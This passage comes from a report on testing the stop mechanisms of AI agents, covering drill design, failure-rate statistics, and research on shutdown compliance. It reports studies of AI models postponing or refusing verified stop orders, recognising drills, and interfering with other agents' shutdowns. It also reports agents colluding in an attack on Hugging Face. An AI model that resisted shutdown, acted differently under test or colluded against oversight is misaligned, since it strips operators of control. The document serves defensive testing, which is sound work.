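The rule for machines is a sensible guide here. Redirection suits an agent that is working properly and needs a new task, while an agent that may itself be the source of danger should be halted, by a controlled sequence if an abrupt stop would cause harm. Because an operator can misjudge which case applies, a redirection should have a halt behind it:

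AG(newest > k → AF≤T (gone(k) ∨ pressed))

If any delegated work still follows an outdated instruction when the time runs out, the stop mechanism orders a full stop, and the specification for halting applies from then on.

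## Testing the stop on the running system

Even if a verifier proves that version C of the purchasing agent halts after every press, the real agent can keep ordering because somebody changed a setting. Pressing the real button is the only way to find such faults. Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several security chiefs said they learned only by testing a kill switch that some of their AI services could not stop at once and needed a series of isolation steps. This evidence is anecdotal, and the security chiefs are unnamed.

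Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. The article also recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will stop. Taken literally, this would make the drill worthless, because an agent with no access would have nothing running to stop. The first drills therefore need a copy of the company's systems, with test suppliers and a test bank that record orders and payments without delivering goods or moving money.

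In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued a guide called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its advice on preparation includes drills, outside auditors and mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, so some drills should begin with a monitor going silent.

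### The drill, step by step

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, sketches a drill for a broadband provider. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending notice to a vendor, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Somebody then checks independently what became of the queued actions, the credentials, the child tasks and the logs. A fuller version for the purchasing agent has seven steps:

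1. The company writes down what will count as a pass: the definition of *halted*, the deadline T, and the number k of orders that may leave after the press.
2. The operator gives the agent representative work. At the time of the press, the queue should hold orders, the price researcher and the remote catalogue comparison should be running, the scheduler should hold a stock check, the backup buyer should be armed, and the test bank should hold a dated payment.
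3. An independent checker confirms that each of these is really there.
4. At a random moment, an authorised person orders the stop through the channel that the company would use in an emergency.
5. At time T, the checker looks for live processes, pending tasks, valid credentials and outside effects.
6. The checker looks again after the longest timer in the system has run out.
7. The operator resets the system.

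Step 3 ensures that a subagent is still running when the stop is pressed. If the price researcher has already finished its work, the drill can pass without testing whether the stop halts subagents. Step 4 uses a random moment because a stop may work while the worker is idle but fail while the worker holds the queue lock.

| The checker looks for | Evidence | What the second look can catch |
|---|---|---|
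| Live processes | Process lists on every machine, and the cloud provider's job list | A program that a supervisor restarted |
| Pending tasks | The queue, the scheduler and the bank's list of dated payments | A task that a delayed message created |
| Valid credentials | An attempt to use each key from a separate machine | A key that a program renewed |
| Outside effects | The logs of the test suppliers and the test bank | An order that left after the deadline |

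The checker should try each key rather than rely on the list of revoked keys, because a revocation may have reached only two of three suppliers. The checker should record the result in a separate column, because a system can be *halted* while a key still works.

Outside logs deserve the most trust because the agent cannot write to them. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this point in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, which advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. The article also criticises the government guide because its monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and the guide does tell organisations to revoke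 credentials after an incident. But the criticism of the guide's monitoring is fair, and it is a reason to give credentials their own row in the table.

Testing also involves looking beyond the agent's own machine. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating a single host may not end an agent's activity. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August.

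The check at time T tests whether the system stopped by the deadline, and the later check tests whether it stayed stopped. A restart between the two shows that the halt didn't last, but the absence of a restart doesn't prove that the system will stay stopped. The checker also has to read the scheduler's entries, because a drill on Friday ends too early to show whether Monday's stock check would still run. In the test copy, engineers can set the clock forward to Monday morning, but a job on the cloud provider's machines will still follow the provider's clock.

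The checker needs testing too. Lu's independent verifier could serve as the checker, but it may still miss things. In one control run, nobody presses the stop button, and the checker should report plenty of activity. In another, engineers start a harmless program that the stop mechanism doesn't know about. If the checker reports that everything has ended, it has missed the program, and its earlier passes are weaker evidence that the stop worked. Engineers can also disable one actuator at a time and compare how the backups perform with what the verifier predicted for a single fault.

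### What 300 clean drills show

Let p be the probability that a drill fails. If the drills are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 passes in a row would have been less than 5% likely. The true rate could be far lower, but these drills can't establish that. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 drills without a failure.

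The probabilistic formula required a halt in at least 99.9% of presses, which would take 3,000 drills without a failure to support. At ten minutes each, those drills take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing, not counting any wait for the second look. One failure in 300 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes a total of 473 drills with no further failures.

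A company that finds and repairs the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier drills tested a different system. The same applies when the supplier updates the language model. An agent whose model changes every month may never accumulate 3,000 drills on one version, so few companies will be able to support a bound of 0.1% with drills alone. Governor Newsom of California seems to want repeated testing. His executive order of 18 September 2026 asks for recommendations on emergency shutdown and says that independent checks of its effectiveness should be ongoing, according to Financial Express.

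It is also easy to run drills that are not independent. Suppose the company runs ten drills a day for 30 days, and the most likely fault is an expired certificate that would make all ten fail on the day it occurs. Each day's drills then count as one test, and 30 days without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the share of bad days. Running 300 copies of the agent in one evening would be even worse, because they would all use the same certificate on the same day.

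### Compliance in 63,000 tests

Much of the published evidence concerns whether the language model obeys a stop order, which is a narrower question than whether its work ends. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off a recording of an agent's work, insert a stop request and let a model respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

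The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for an agent to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. The researchers tried six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

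Individual models varied widely around those averages. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of its Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any collection. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the identity check had confirmed that the operator's request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

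The signature check still seems to help a great deal. In a smaller set of tests without it (300 responses from each model on each of two collections), non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. With the check, Fable 5's non-compliance was zero. Biyani and colleagues also planted stop requests in data files that the agents read, which the agents should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop, so a company's drills should include some forged requests.

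None of these figures shows whether work stopped. The tests blocked every task command that a model proposed, so no job was running that could continue after the stop order. A reply of "terminate" only acknowledges the order, and Biyani and colleagues note that it does not establish that the process has shut down permanently. The planner in version A could comply in all its tests while the worker kept ordering. Conversely, OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a model that does not comply. The tests also leave out resistance before the order arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to give the order could still get a perfect score.

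Four of the models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, showed no non-compliance in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. If those tests were independent, the upper bound on each model's non-compliance rate would be 0.1%. But they reuse 50 sessions, 60 times each. If the tests within a session always passed or failed together, there would in effect be only 50 independent tests, and the bound would be 5.8%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between. Biyani and colleagues allow for this problem in their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

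### When the agent can tell that it is a drill

The bound of 1% applies to drills. It carries over to emergencies only if the system behaves the same way in both, and a language model may recognise a test and adjust. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction r of the drills and always stops in those, but fails to stop in the others with probability q. The failure rate in drills is then (1 − r)q, and 300 clean drills show that this is below about 1%. The rate that matters in an emergency, q, can be as high as

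0.01 / (1 − r)

If the agent recognises half the drills, q may be as high as 2%. If it recognises nine in ten, q may be as high as 10%, and if it recognises 99 in 100, the drills put no limit on q.

Nobody can measure r directly, but Biyani and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the average score was 0.948 for SWE-bench, 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 0.807, so the SWE-chat tests, which are based on developers' sessions, looked about as natural to the judges as real conversations. Before the stop request appeared, the SWE-chat recordings scored only 0.430, so the request itself looked suspicious. These scores are the judges' opinions, and the models under test may have noticed more or less.

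An agent might behave differently when it suspects a test, which suggests running drills unannounced, during ordinary work, and with a stop order that looks the same as a real one. A stop mechanism that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation is less exposed to this problem, but the agent could still distort the test by delegating less when it suspects one. The mechanism would then have less delegated work to stop than in a real emergency.

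People and machines also behave differently in drills. The operator is at her desk and the cloud provider and agent are working normally, whereas a company usually presses a stop button because something has gone wrong. Some drills should start from a simulated malfunction, such as a planner that approves two orders a second, to test the stop mechanism against a growing queue.

### Agents in teams

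In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues tested whether 17 models, acting as AI agents, would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to Financial Express, they found interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs. Interference became more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but did not eliminate it.

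The 38.3% figure pools results from 17 models, and because the environments were artificial, it does not estimate how often deployed agents would do this. The results also do not show that an agent could defeat a well-designed stop mechanism. The comparison with the control runs is more useful than either percentage because it suggests that a company that runs stop drills on one agent at a time could miss a large part of the problem.

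*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they allow people to oversee them and intervene, but stop being corrigible as a group once they act strategically towards one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that companies should run stand-down drills on agents working as a team.

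For the purchasing agent, this means two kinds of drill. In one, the operator stops everything at once. In the other, she stops only the price researcher while the planner keeps running, and the checker looks at whether the planner tries to delay the stop, restart the researcher or hand its work elsewhere. The second drill is a fair test only if the planner still needs the researcher, for example to finish a price comparison.

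### When nobody orders the stop

A drill that begins when someone presses the stop button does not test whether anyone would press it in a real incident. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and two language models from different laboratories coded them independently under a protocol fixed in advance. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis.

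This is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because the sample leaves out many successful stops. A system that somebody stops before it does any harm is unlikely to appear in a collection of harms. Using two models as coders guards against the quirks of either one, but both could make the same mistake on a vague report. Deciding whether a stop would have been possible also requires a judgement about something that never happened.

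Perez asked what was missing in cases where a stop was possible but absent. According to Financial Express, the September version of the paper attributed the gap to law in four out of five cases. In the October version, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems. A purchasing agent is an agentic system whose harms are economic, so its owner has reason to test both the stop mechanism and the people with authority to use it.

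A working stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. One morning in February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The marked stop button would have passed an inspection that morning, but Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without touching it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

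OpenAI's September incident failed at the same step. NDTV reports that a person acknowledged the alert, but the training run continued until somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Nothing in this account suggests that the manual stop failed once somebody used it, so AG(pressed → AF halted) may well have held throughout. But the response would have missed the decision deadline, which requires someone to dismiss an alert or order a stop within 30 minutes. Acknowledging an alert does neither, and the delay was about five times the limit.

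A drill for this link starts with a staged alert, preferably at three in the morning, and measures how long someone takes to order the stop or dismiss the alert. In some drills, testers should switch off the automatic stop without warning, since staff who expect the system to stop by itself may wait for it to do so.

Such a response can be quick. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that on 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own test of AI agents' hacking skills, and that it terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

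In the July attack the break came earlier still. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it had no means of halting them at their source. OpenAI had no reason to order a stop on account of the intrusion until it knew whose agents they were. The stop formulas say nothing about this period, because they require nothing until *pressed* is true. The missing requirement concerns detection:

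AG(out of bounds → AF≤T alert)

where *out of bounds* is true when any of the agents acts outside its permitted scope. A verifier can check this only for the kinds of activity that the world model includes. On the running system, outsiders may be the first to notice. By TechRadar's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent activity between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. The government guide recommends a channel for incoming reports, and the company can test it by having one of its test suppliers complain about a strange order.

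### Before the agent runs again

Suppose the company finds that its purchasing agent has been placing unauthorised orders. It revokes the worker's keys, rebuilds the gateway and lets the agent resume. The next day, the agent starts placing unauthorised orders again.

There are two ways this could have happened. If a forgotten helper survived the stop, the system was never *halted*, and the restart broke the rule against early resets. The checker's second look should have found the helper. The other possibility is that everything had ended and the restarted planner simply did the same thing again. In that case the whole specification may be true, since a lasting halt lasts only until an authorised reset. The fault then lies in the decision to reset, and the company needs a condition on that decision as well:

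AG(reset → cause removed ∧ controls tested)

The criteria for the label *controls tested* can come from the agencies' guide. According to National Law Review, the guide says that before a restart, organisations should rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work, and document the risk they are accepting. *Cause removed* is harder to establish because it depends on a correct diagnosis.

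Perez finds that current legal provisions on stopping AI contain almost nothing on how a system should restart. He gives an example of a restart that depended on evidence. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, citing a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages over the following weeks, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method.

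The guide also suggests replaying the events that led to the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Replays need the same statistics as drills. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an agent that behaves well in one replay may fail the next. If the replays are independent, ten without a failure put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, compared with 95% after only one.
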